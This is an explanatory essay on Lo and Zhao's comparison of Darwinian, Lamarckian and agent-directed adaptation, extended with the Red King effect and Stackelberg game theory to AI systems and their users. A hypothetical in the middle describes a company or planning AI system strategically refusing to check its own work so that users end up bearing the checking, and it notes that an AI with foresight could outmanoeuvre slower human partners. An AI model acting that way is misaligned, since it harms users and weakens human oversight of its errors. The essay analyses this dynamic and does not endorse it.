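In November 2026, Lo and Zhao compared three ways in which a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherited, and the better-adapted ones leave more offspring. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they also decide how many variants of themselves to try, then keep the best.

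In Lo and Zhao's main example, only one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour for the new environment. They measured how long the population took to recover 99 per cent of the growth it was losing through the wrong behaviour. Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations and Lamarckian evolution took 22. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations when each agent tried one variant per generation, and 3.9 when each tried ten.

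Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if learning is effective enough. In this example, learning has to close about 8 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation, and Lo and Zhao assumed 10 per cent. Much of the Darwinian delay occurs because few individuals start with the right behaviour.

The difference is even larger in years. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, 6.2 generations take about one and a half to six years, while 145 human generations of 25 to 30 years would take about 4,000. But people can adapt without waiting for their genes to change. They learn and teach their children, so human culture is closer to the Lamarckian case. A person can stop using a bad chatbot in an afternoon, though laws and habits shared by millions of people usually take much longer to change.

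Speed is an advantage in Lo and Zhao's model because the environment doesn't respond to the population. In a mutualism, the environment includes a partner that responds, and a fast species can lose by adapting to that partner's present behaviour before the partner has changed. Lo and Zhao don't model how partners divide the benefits, so their ranking doesn't contradict the Red King effect.

### A partner that can think ahead

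The fast species in the Red King model loses because it does whatever benefits it most at the moment. A company, or an AI system that can plan, could do better.

Suppose someone has to check an AI system's work for mistakes. Checking benefits both the company and its users. The payoffs are the ones in the table, with users as the slow side. If both check, they share the effort and get 1.5 each. If only one checks, that side gets 1 and the other gets 2. If neither checks, both get 0.

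Half of the users check at first. A company that follows immediate results also checks, because checking gives it 1.25 instead of 1. Users gradually notice that they can rely on it and stop checking, and the company ends with 1. A company with foresight accepts the loss of 0.25 at the start and refuses to check. Its users slowly learn that they have to do the checking themselves, and the company ends with 2. Foresight removes the users' advantage, and their slowness only determines how long the company has to wait.

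If almost everyone checks at the start, the company doesn't even need foresight, because it can stop checking as soon as doing so benefits it, long before its users have changed their habits. Changing slowly helps people who are holding out for better terms but disadvantages people who are already giving a lot.

People can plan too. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* studies games between a leader who can reason and followers that evolve. A naive leader ignores the followers' evolution and often takes the strongest action available, while a better-informed one predicts how they will respond. For now, people are better placed to be the leader. The agents in Lo and Zhao's model choose how much to search, but they don't predict how a partner will react to what they find. An AI system that could predict this would have foresight as well as speed.

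Slowness might still be useful in bargaining. Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which makes a threat believable because the species cannot quickly back down. A law that takes years to repeal can have the same effect. If it requires companies to check their models, a company gains little by refusing for a month in the hope that legislators will give in. A company that can change its model overnight has more trouble making its own threats believable, because everyone knows it could back down just as quickly. But bad laws are also hard to change, and a threat to stop using AI is believable only if people can manage without it.
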